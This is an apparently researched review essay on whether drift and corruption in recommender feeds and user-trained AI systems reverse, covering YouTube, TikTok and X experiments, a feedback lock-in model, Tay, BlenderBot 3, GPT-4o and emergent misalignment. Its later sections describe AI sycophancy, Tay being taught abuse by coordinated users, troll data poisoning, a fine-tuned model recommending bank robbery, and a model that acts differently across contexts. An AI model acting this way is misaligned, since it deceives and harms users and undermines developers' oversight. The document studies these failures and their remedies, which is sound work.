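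Cooking videos came to dominate three of the four feeds. The eight climate accounts saw six climate videos in total over 15 days, and the vaccine accounts saw 126 vaccine videos. The flat-earth accounts saw 735 on their topic, but cooking dominated their feeds too after five days. Only US politics, with 5,117 videos, stayed ahead of cooking throughout. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally popular.

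This pull toward cooking would quickly erase a corrupted interest in flat-earth theories, but it would erase an honest interest too. The accounts that wanted videos debunking the flat earth saw about eight videos on the topic on average, far fewer than the accounts that wanted videos promoting it. For most of these topics, the feed moved toward something popular and harmless, whatever the user had chosen.

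### Bots change on command

In each test of forgetting, a researcher decided when the account's behavior would change. People who have spent months on far-right videos may not want to watch 30 moderate ones, and their feed could return to what it was without their opinions doing so.

In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues took 125 real viewing histories and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each. One bot then continued with the videos the person had actually watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The recommendations would have moved these viewers toward the center, but they chose more partisan videos instead.

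Bots also stick to one interest more than people do. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), real TikTok users' interests change often, and their recommendations don't reflect their most recent activity. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so their figure of 30 videos can't be converted into a number of days for an ordinary user. Platforms may also treat bots differently. In account records requested from TikTok under European privacy law, Mosnar and colleagues found signs that the platform may have ignored some of their bots' likes and follows.

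### One account is not the platform

These audits corrupted the histories of individual accounts. The model that YouTube uses for everyone stayed practically the same, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots watched about 200,000 videos on a site with more than 2.6 billion users. When a bot began to watch moderate news, the model could still use other people's behavior to predict what moderate viewers like.

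A coordinated campaign could corrupt what a recommender learns across all its users. Suppose thousands of fake accounts watch cooking videos and then a certain conspiracy channel, until the recommender learns that the two go together. It would then suggest the channel to real people who like cooking, including those with new accounts, and clearing their histories wouldn't help. An audit like the ones above could miss the problem because it would compare two affected accounts and find no difference.

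Testing recovery from such a campaign would require a different baseline. Outside researchers could record what new accounts see on the targeted topic and on similar untargeted ones, before and after a platform removes a known network of fake accounts. The platform could retrain a copy of its model without the fake accounts' data and compare it with the original. The copy would still reflect some of the manipulation because, as with deleted fake votes, the real clicks that the fake accounts attracted would remain in the data.

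## Do people's views return when the algorithm is switched off?

The bots in the YouTube audits had no opinions, so researchers could measure only what the platform showed the bots. The best evidence on whether people's views recover comes from the seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, which compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

No outsider manipulated the feeds for this study, so it tests whether drift in users' views reverses in general, rather than after manipulation specifically. Drift here means any difference the algorithm made to people's views, harmful or not.

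### Switching on and switching off

About a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed. The share of their policy priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, was 4.7 percentage points higher. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

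Everyone else had started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. Moving them to the chronological feed changed none of these answers detectably.

| Feed before and during the study | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
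| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

On all four measures, the people who used only the chronological feed differed from the other groups. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm had reached roughly the level of its established users, while established users who went without it had stayed where they were.

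About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample can't explain the missing effect of switching the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a full reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if the two effects were equal and opposite, chance would produce an asymmetry this large less than once in 100 experiments.

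Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other (*affective polarization*). The shift in views on current issues came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

### Stored in the follow list

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect persisted after it was switched off because people had started following new accounts while it was on. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts on the algorithmic feed and 21.5% on the chronological one, while news outlets wrote 11% and 27%, respectively. People who were new to the algorithmic feed then began following more conservative activists, but not more liberal ones.

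This changed the chronological feed they would return to. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. There was no such gap before the experiment. But fewer than 600 people provided feed data at the end, and the true difference could plausibly be between about 3 and 15 points.

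People rarely undo such changes on their own. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024) tracked about 900,000 Twitter users who followed some 5,000 spreaders of health misinformation. Over six months, followers dropped only 0.52% of these connections per month. If the rate stayed constant, half of the connections would still exist after 11 years, and fewer than 1% would disappear during a seven-week experiment. Prompting people may not help much either. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudging people who followed misinformation did not change their follow networks.

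In the social media simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the chronological feed shows each user only accounts whose posts they have already shared. Switching off the algorithm therefore spreads users' attention more evenly among those accounts, but it can't introduce new ones.

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), which summarizes the X study, states that the accounts people kept following explain the asymmetry. The study itself states only that they help explain it, which seems right. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, but views of Zelensky shifted by 7.4. If both estimates are accurate, some people changed their views without following a conservative account for the first time. They may have added to the ones they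 already followed, or the posts the algorithm showed them may have been enough to change their views.

### Is this hysteresis?

To demonstrate hysteresis, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for a group of people, switch it off again, and find that their views did not return to what they were before. No participant in this experiment went through both changes.

Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, says the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed". But the participants who moved to the chronological feed were already using the algorithm when the study began, and nobody had recorded their views before they first used it. The questions about policy and current events appeared only in the final survey, so the study did not track any individual's views on these issues over time, though random assignment still allows a fair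 comparison between groups.

The asymmetry might also come from differences between the people who had used each feed. Users have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to remove these differences, and the asymmetry remained. They also used participants' characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. This predicted choice did not explain who reacted to a switch, but the feed people had actually used did.

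The two main remaining explanations are past exposure to the algorithm and unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Suppose some people ignore political posts wherever they appear. They would have little reason to leave the default feed, and the algorithm would never have changed their views, so switching it off would have no effect on them.

The participants who began on the chronological feed also give some reason to doubt that the algorithm's effects are permanent. The algorithmic feed is the default, so many of them had presumably used it before. If its effects never wore off, these people would already have had them, and another seven weeks should have made little difference. The earlier effects may have faded, but these people may also have left the algorithmic feed too quickly to be influenced, or the algorithm may have changed since then.

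#### The posts did not go away

Among participants who recorded their feeds, switching off the algorithm increased posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and reduced posts from liberal activists. It did not significantly change the overall share of conservative posts, so if those posts had shifted people's views, the people who switched off the algorithm were still seeing them.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that exposure persists than that opinions persist. People might return to their earlier views fairly quickly if the posts stopped, but in this experiment the posts mostly continued.

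#### Seven weeks is short

Even if the algorithm had changed established users' views, the experiment couldn't distinguish a slow recovery from lock-in. If it had moved them by 0.12 standard deviations, as it did the newcomers, they could have lost about a fifth of that shift during the seven weeks, and the change would have been within the margin of error. At that rate, the shift would halve roughly every 20 weeks, and about 16% of it would remain after a year.

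Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid also said it was unknown whether the effect lasts in the long term, grows or fades, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

### Two readings of the Meta experiment

Before the X study, the main evidence came from Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

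People spent much less time on the platforms. Both feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Let E be the effect that the algorithm had already had on people's views, and r the fraction of it that wears off during the experiment. Switching off the algorithm then changes views by

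−r × E.

Switching off the algorithm won't change people's views if the algorithm never affected those views (E = 0), or if it did but none of the effect wore off (r = 0). If the effect were 0.12 standard deviations and 5% of it wore off over three months, views would change by 0.006 standard deviations, far too little to detect. The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, so it can't distinguish an algorithm that had no effect from one with lasting effects.

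The X experiment estimates E, although from different people. The estimate makes a lasting effect more plausible on X, but it may not apply to Facebook, which had a different owner and different content. Another possible explanation for Meta's result is that the chronological feed's effects canceled out, because it increased some kinds of content that might polarize people and reduced others.

Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though this result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold. People who leave no longer see posts from the accounts they follow, so these results are consistent with drift stored in the follow list. But leaving also frees up time and removes everything else on the platform, so it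 isn't a clean test of that idea.

### What happens when the posts do change?

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the posts people saw without changing their feed setting. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After a three-day baseline, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

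After a week, compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals at least three years of change in Americans' feelings toward the other party.

Everyone in this experiment was already using X's algorithm, and some of their feelings improved within a week when hostile posts largely disappeared. This gives reason to doubt that the algorithm's established users can no longer be influenced. It also fits the idea that switching off the algorithm failed to change views because users kept seeing conservative posts. The comparison is loose, though, because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about the other party, which did not change in either direction in Gauthier and colleagues' study.

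The similar effects also came from very different changes in exposure. One group saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts than its control group, while the other saw 23% more. Adding a few hostile posts may therefore harm people as much as removing most of them helps. But both estimates are uncertain, so the true effects could differ a lot in size. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been unlike what people usually saw.

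Neither result tests recovery, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not in that survey. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the emotional effects were short-lived. This is fairly weak evidence, because the survey used a coarser scale and asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion over the previous week.

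#### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

A short session with a slanted recommender seems to change people's views very little. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, while others got an even split.

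The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their policy views. Conservatives who received them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives with balanced recommendations, and liberals chose 6 points more. The experiments could reliably detect shifts in policy views of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a few small shifts appeared, all in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The opening video had clearer effects on moderates, so the survey could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which became increasingly extreme, again with little effect on their attitudes.

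Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu, Hu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on small groups of vulnerable people. The experiments also couldn't show whether people's views recover, because the recommendations barely shifted them.

### Changes that lasted for months

*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* comes closest to testing what happens when people empty their follow lists. In two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effects lasted at least six months.

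This is encouraging because it suggests that people's attitudes can improve when they unfollow the accounts that sustain the hostility. It also suggests that follow lists preserve good changes as well as bad ones. If people seldom follow those influencers again, one round of unfollowing could keep their feeds calmer for months. But the lasting improvement doesn't prove that opinions stay changed on their own, because the feeds presumably stayed changed too.

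Attitudes can also persist without a feed to maintain them. *Durably reducing partisan animosity* describes a survey experiment that used three brief treatments over a week. People saw members of the two parties getting along, received accurate information about each other's views, and learned what the parties had in common. Their animosity fell and stayed lower for at least a month. They had no follow list maintaining the change, so they must have retained it themselves. Some of the drift on X could persist in the same way, and cleaning up the follow list would then not be enough to reverse it.

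### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would start with people who have never used the algorithmic feed, or have at least avoided it for a long time. Researchers would ask them about their policy views, randomly assign them to four groups, and survey them again every month.

| Group | First seven weeks | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Chronological | Chronological |
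| Always exposed | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| Switched back | Algorithmic | Chronological |
| Switched back and cleaned up | Algorithmic | Chronological, without accounts found through the algorithm |

If the views of people who switched back gradually approached those of the never-exposed group, they would be recovering. If their views remained different but the group with cleaned-up follow lists recovered, the follow list would be keeping their views from returning. If neither group recovered, people would probably be keeping the changed views on their own, although six months might be too short to rule out a slow return.

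The cleanup should remove only the accounts that people found through the algorithm. Restoring the old follow list would also remove accounts they discovered through friends or the news, which they would have followed anyway. X could use its records to identify which accounts people found through the algorithm, but outside researchers would probably have to rely on participants' browser data.

The experiment would need about 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if half of a 0.12 standard-deviation shift remained. Gauthier and colleagues had only about 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed. Asking people the same questions before and after would reduce the number needed to about 2,200 per group if their answers at the two times had a correlation of 0.7.

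Some participants could also use the algorithmic feed for one week and others for six months before switching back, to check whether only long exposure leaves a lasting difference.

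## Do language models that learn from users settle on shared errors?

X's feed shows posts that people wrote, whereas a chatbot generates its own answers for millions of users. The company that runs it may train the next version on what those users type. If users repeat the chatbot's claims, the next version will learn those claims as if they were independent evidence.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can't easily change. This can happen without a manipulator, but anyone who corrupts the loop early enough could influence which beliefs become permanent.

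### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a local mushroom is safe to eat, and the chatbot learns this. When they later ask about the mushroom, the chatbot answers that it is safe. They take this as a second opinion and repeat the claim more confidently, and the chatbot learns from that too. Both have become more confident, even though the person's original claim is still the only evidence.

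Qiu and colleagues turn this into a model with N participants, one language model and N − 1 users, who all estimate an unknown number. At every step, each participant takes a new, imperfect measurement. Participant i's private estimate m_i is the average of their own measurements, and their overall belief b_i also takes in what others report. Each has a *precision*, which measures how much evidence is behind it: p_i for the private estimate and q_i for the overall belief. The updates are

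q_i(t + 1) = p_i(t + 1) + Σ_j w_ij q_j(t)

b_i(t + 1) = [p_i(t + 1) m_i(t + 1) + Σ_j w_ij q_j(t) b_j(t)] / q_i(t + 1).

Here w_ij is participant i's trust in participant j. When w_ij is 1, i takes j's stated evidence at face value, and when it is 0.1, i gives that evidence a tenth of the weight. Each user communicates only with the language model. The model's trust in each user is λ1, and each user's trust in the model is λ2.

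The mistake is in the sums, which treat every report as independent, although the model's belief already contains the users' own. To see when this matters, follow one user's report around the loop. The model counts it at λ1 times its original weight and passes it on to all N − 1 users, who each count it at λ1λ2 times. Added up over all the users, the report now has

(N − 1)λ1λ2

times the weight it started with. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether this multiplier is above 1. If it is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges to the true value. If it is above 1, old evidence multiplies while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate, and the probability that beliefs converge to the true value is zero.

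The table works this out for 100 users and one language model (N = 101).

| Trust each way | Multiplier per circuit | Weight of a single report after five circuits | Long-run share of the first circuit's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 6 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1,024 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 25 | about 10 million | 96% |

Trust above 0.1 each way is therefore enough for lock-in. (The last column assumes that each circuit brings the same amount of new evidence and that the language model has none of its own.)

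The theorem is stated for the private estimates, but these can't lock in. Each is a plain average of a participant's own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever anyone else reports. The proof in the appendix tracks the error in the overall beliefs, so the theorem must be meant to apply to those.

A belief counts as false here unless it is exactly right, so a locked-in false belief may be only slightly wrong. At a multiplier of 4, with one measurement per user per circuit, the users' independent errors mostly cancel out, and the final belief is typically off by only about 8% of the error in a single measurement. Lock-in is still harmful because confidence in the belief grows without limit, so later evidence can't correct it. Errors that the first users share don't cancel out, and a manipulator would supply errors of this kind.

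Corrupting users' evidence moves the final belief far more when it happens early. At a multiplier of 4, if manipulators shift all the new measurements by 10 units in the first circuit only, the final belief moves by 7.5 units. The same shift in only the fifth circuit moves it by 0.03 units. The loop that preserves early corruption also protects against later corruption of the users' evidence. It doesn't protect against someone altering the model's answers directly, because users will adopt the altered answers and return them with all the accumulated confidence.

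### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents and an "authority" they consulted. The agents started with opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority read and answered the agents' opinions, and the agents updated them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. The agents began divided on this, with an average near the middle of the scale, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9.

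The instructions probably contributed to this. The authority had to adopt one of the existing opinions, and even in the plain voter model, repeatedly copying existing opinions eventually eliminates all but one. The agents had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and could not call the issue complex, which left little room for moderate views. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it couldn't test whether evidence would have brought the agents back.

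Qiu and colleagues also studied real conversations, using WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop is at work, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a newer version of a model, because the new version may have learned from more recent users.

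The first prediction had mixed results. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, with significant increases on three of the six measures. Variety also tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light users, possibly because people who got less out of the chatbot stopped using it. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three version switches in the data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, though only two were statistically significant.

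Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it supports the hypothesis only indirectly. A new version of the chatbot differs from the old one in many ways, so a drop in variety doesn't show that it had absorbed its users' opinions. Less variety also doesn't mean more error, since people may have settled on the few subjects where they found the chatbot useful.

### Bias passed from people to AI and back

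Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias through one cycle of feedback between people and an AI. Fifty volunteers glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the volunteers answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labeled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

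Another 50 people then did the task, seeing the program's answer after each of their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the program's answers and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks. These were their first answers to each set, given before the program's answer appeared, so they had learned the bias rather than just copying the program.

Glickman and Sharot think the program exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Double counting can't explain it, since the program learned from each answer only as a separate example. But if the labels contain little information about the faces, a program can improve its score by leaning toward the more common answer. To check this, they trained the program on two more sets of labels, both 53% "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the program's bias was 3 percentage points, the same as in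 the labels. When the labels were otherwise random, it called every set of faces "more sad". A model that learns from users may therefore exaggerate their errors most on questions where their answers are little better than guesses.

The bias did not grow when people took the program's place. Volunteers who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. People who then saw those volunteers' answers stayed close to 51%. An accurate program improved people's judgment in a task about moving dots, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

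Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had a similar effect on social judgments. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. When people chose the most likely financial manager from six faces, they picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% of the time after. There was no such increase among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

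People working without AI showed signs of becoming less biased over time. The first group's "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones. But nobody in Glickman and Sharot's study went back to working alone after using the biased program, so we don't know whether the learned bias would have faded in the same way. Vicente and Matute's volunteers did go back to working alone, and many kept making the AI's mistakes. Glickman and Sharot also never retrained the program on the last group's answers, which would have shown whether a second round makes the bias worse.

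### Would users keep trusting the model?

The lock-in result assumes that people never discount a claim they have already heard and that trust stays the same. The first assumption has some support. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Weaver and colleagues (2007), who found that one person repeating an opinion can make it seem widely held, even to listeners who know it is the same person. It also cites Enke and Zimmermann (2019) on people's tendency to overlook that several signals share a source.

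The threshold doesn't require the stronger assumption that users neglect repetition completely. At trust of 0.2 each way, users would have to discount the model's answers by a further three quarters just to reach the threshold. They would also have to notice the model's influence. In the moving-dots task, a biased program and an accurate one affected people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

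Trust also depends on whether people think they are dealing with an AI or a person. In the face experiment, people changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as an AI's, people changed theirs 32% of the time. This suggests that the label alone can greatly increase the influence of the same information, though it isn't a measurement of λ2.

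People may trust a chatbot even more when it agrees with them. The 2026 review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, *sycophantic* AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily, made people trust and depend on it more. If a chatbot learns someone's mistake and repeats it back, that person may trust the chatbot more, which strengthens the loop.

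Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to trust that varies between users and over time. Beliefs still lock in if trust changes slowly enough and the sum of λ1λ2 over all users stays above some fixed number greater than 1. The extension doesn't cover a sudden loss of trust, which could reverse the lock-in. If repeated evidence outweighs people's private evidence a million to one, and a scandal then cuts trust to 0.05 each way, the repeated evidence loses three quarters of its weight per circuit. After ten circuits it weighs about as much as the private evidence, and it keeps shrinking. Lock-in therefore lasts only as long as trust does in this model. Real people would probably recover less easily, because the model assumes that they remember their own evidence separately from what the chatbot told them.

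Lock-in also depends on how the language model combines reports. If it averages them instead of adding them up, λ1 is effectively 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier is λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than their own evidence, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

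### Training a model to recognize repetition

The model would stop double counting if it could tell a new observation from an old one that had come back. Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to make this distinction, using invented yes-or-no cases. Each case included the initial probability of "yes", the track records of several people, and a list of reports. Every report stated whether its author had made a new measurement or was relaying someone else's.

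For example, suppose there is a 65% chance that a valve is open. Ava, who got 8 of her last 10 checks right, measures it and reports that it is open. By the formula Huang and colleagues use, her report triples the odds, which raises the probability to 85%. Cleo then repeats what Ava wrote. The probability should stay at 85%, but a model that counted Cleo's report as a second measurement of the same quality would raise it to 94%.

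The training grouped different versions of the same case. It penalized a model if its answer changed when a version added only repeats, or if its response to a new measurement depended on how many repeats came before it. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained other copies only to give the right probability for each version separately.

They then added eight repeats in a row, each quoting the model's own previous answer. The comparison models drifted by 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, which is like moving from 50% to about 74%. The models with the new training drifted by about 0.1, or 89% to 91% less, which is like moving from 50% to between 52% and 53%.

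After the new training, the models still responded to new measurements, and their errors in doing so fell by 41% to 44%. The comparison models hardly distinguished a new measurement from a repeat. The difference in their responses was 3% to 7% of what it should have been, compared with 77% to 78% after the new training.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which trust changes, with people trusting and repeating an answer more when the model is more confident in it. If trust starts at 0.8, one simulated person repeats an answer that the model gives with 60% confidence, two repeat it at 90%, and three at 99%. After three rounds without new evidence, the new training had reduced drift by 71% for Qwen and 91% for Phi. The models with the new training were also more accurate once a new measurement arrived.

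If the weight that a chatbot gives to returning claims also fell by 90%, a multiplier of 4 would drop to 0.4, well below the threshold for lock-in. This would be much harder to achieve with real text, because people rarely write down where they got a claim, whereas the cases used by Huang and colleagues always correctly stated each report's origin. They didn't test false labels, and a manipulator who presented copies as new measurements would presumably get them counted in full. The training also changes only the model, so users who mistake its answers for a second opinion will still become too confident.

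### Three chatbots that learned from the public

#### Tay

According to the BBC's *Tay*, users mounted a coordinated attack in 2016 that taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft's outside intervention came too early to show whether ordinary conversations would have diluted what the attackers had taught Tay.

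#### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022 with a more cautious plan. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users could rate each reply, but the model did not change while people talked to it. Meta intended to collect conversations, retrain the model on them in batches and release new versions, which left time to remove hostile users' data before the model learned from it.

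Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from users when some of them are adversarial. They trained a program to recognize offensive messages, using a small set of examples that users had labeled as safe or unsafe. When the users were honest, it misclassified 4% of test messages. When half of them were "trolls" who reversed 80% of their labels, it misclassified 31%.

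The best filter brought it down to 12%, compared with 8% for an ideal filter that had perfect information about which data came from trolls. It trained models on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagreed with the models' too often, the filter dropped everything from that user. It then removed the remaining suspicious labels individually. Checking all of a user's labels together helps because a user may get one wrong by accident, but probably not eight out of ten.

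The same filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against a subtler attack, in which trolls submitted only offensive messages without obvious swear words and marked them all as safe. A simpler filter that only removed whole users raised it to 38%, even though everything it removed came from trolls. This matters for live systems because most conversations are unlabeled. In the BlenderBot 3 conversations that Ju and colleagues examined, nobody had marked the users' messages as unsafe, so any hostile ones looked just like this attack. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Filtering by user still helped identify the bad messages.

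Learning from the public seems to have helped overall. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), human judges preferred BlenderBot 3x, a version further trained on the collected data, to the original, though some problems remained. But people chose what the model would learn from, so this is a case of prevention and doesn't show whether a corrupted BlenderBot would have recovered as more users talked to it.

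#### GPT-4o

The clearest case of user feedback failing to correct a problem is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. No attackers were involved. The update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

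A hypothetical example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the balanced answer wins by 0.4 points. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

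OpenAI released the update after its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

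OpenAI fixed GPT-4o by rolling it back to an earlier version, not by training it further on user ratings. Those ratings had helped cause the problem, so more training on them would probably have made it worse. The rollback left untested whether further training could have removed the flattery from the model's weights. Users may also have kept beliefs that the model encouraged in those few days. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's stored memories of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

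OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret taking flattering advice. But long-term satisfaction still comes from people the model has influenced, so it isn't an independent anchor. If sycophancy makes people trust a chatbot more, as Cheng and colleagues found, they may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

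## Can corruption that was trained in be trained out?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version. That works only if a clean version exists and is recent enough to be worth using. A developer who finds the problem months later may have to keep the model and train it further. The result then depends largely on when the bad data arrived and whether the new training distinguishes harmful behavior from good.

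### Broad harm from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further (*fine-tuned* it) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was robbing a bank.

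They also looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The insecure code therefore seems to have amplified a character that GPT-4o had already learned in *pretraining*, its first and by far largest round of training, on general text.

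If so, a little good data could plausibly suppress the character again. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. So about 120 good examples largely reversed the effect of 6,000 bad ones, although fewer bad examples might have been enough to cause it.

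Recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misaligned behavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after about five times as much retraining. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly stops the harm from spreading, while good data from the same subject does more to reverse the original lesson.

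A model could therefore relapse in ways that the standard test questions would miss. The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues, without experiments, that a model trained on one objective after another may learn a separate behavior for each if it can tell the training environments apart. Such a model could be polite in conversation but malicious during a programming task. To check, researchers could put the standard test questions inside requests that resemble the original bad data.

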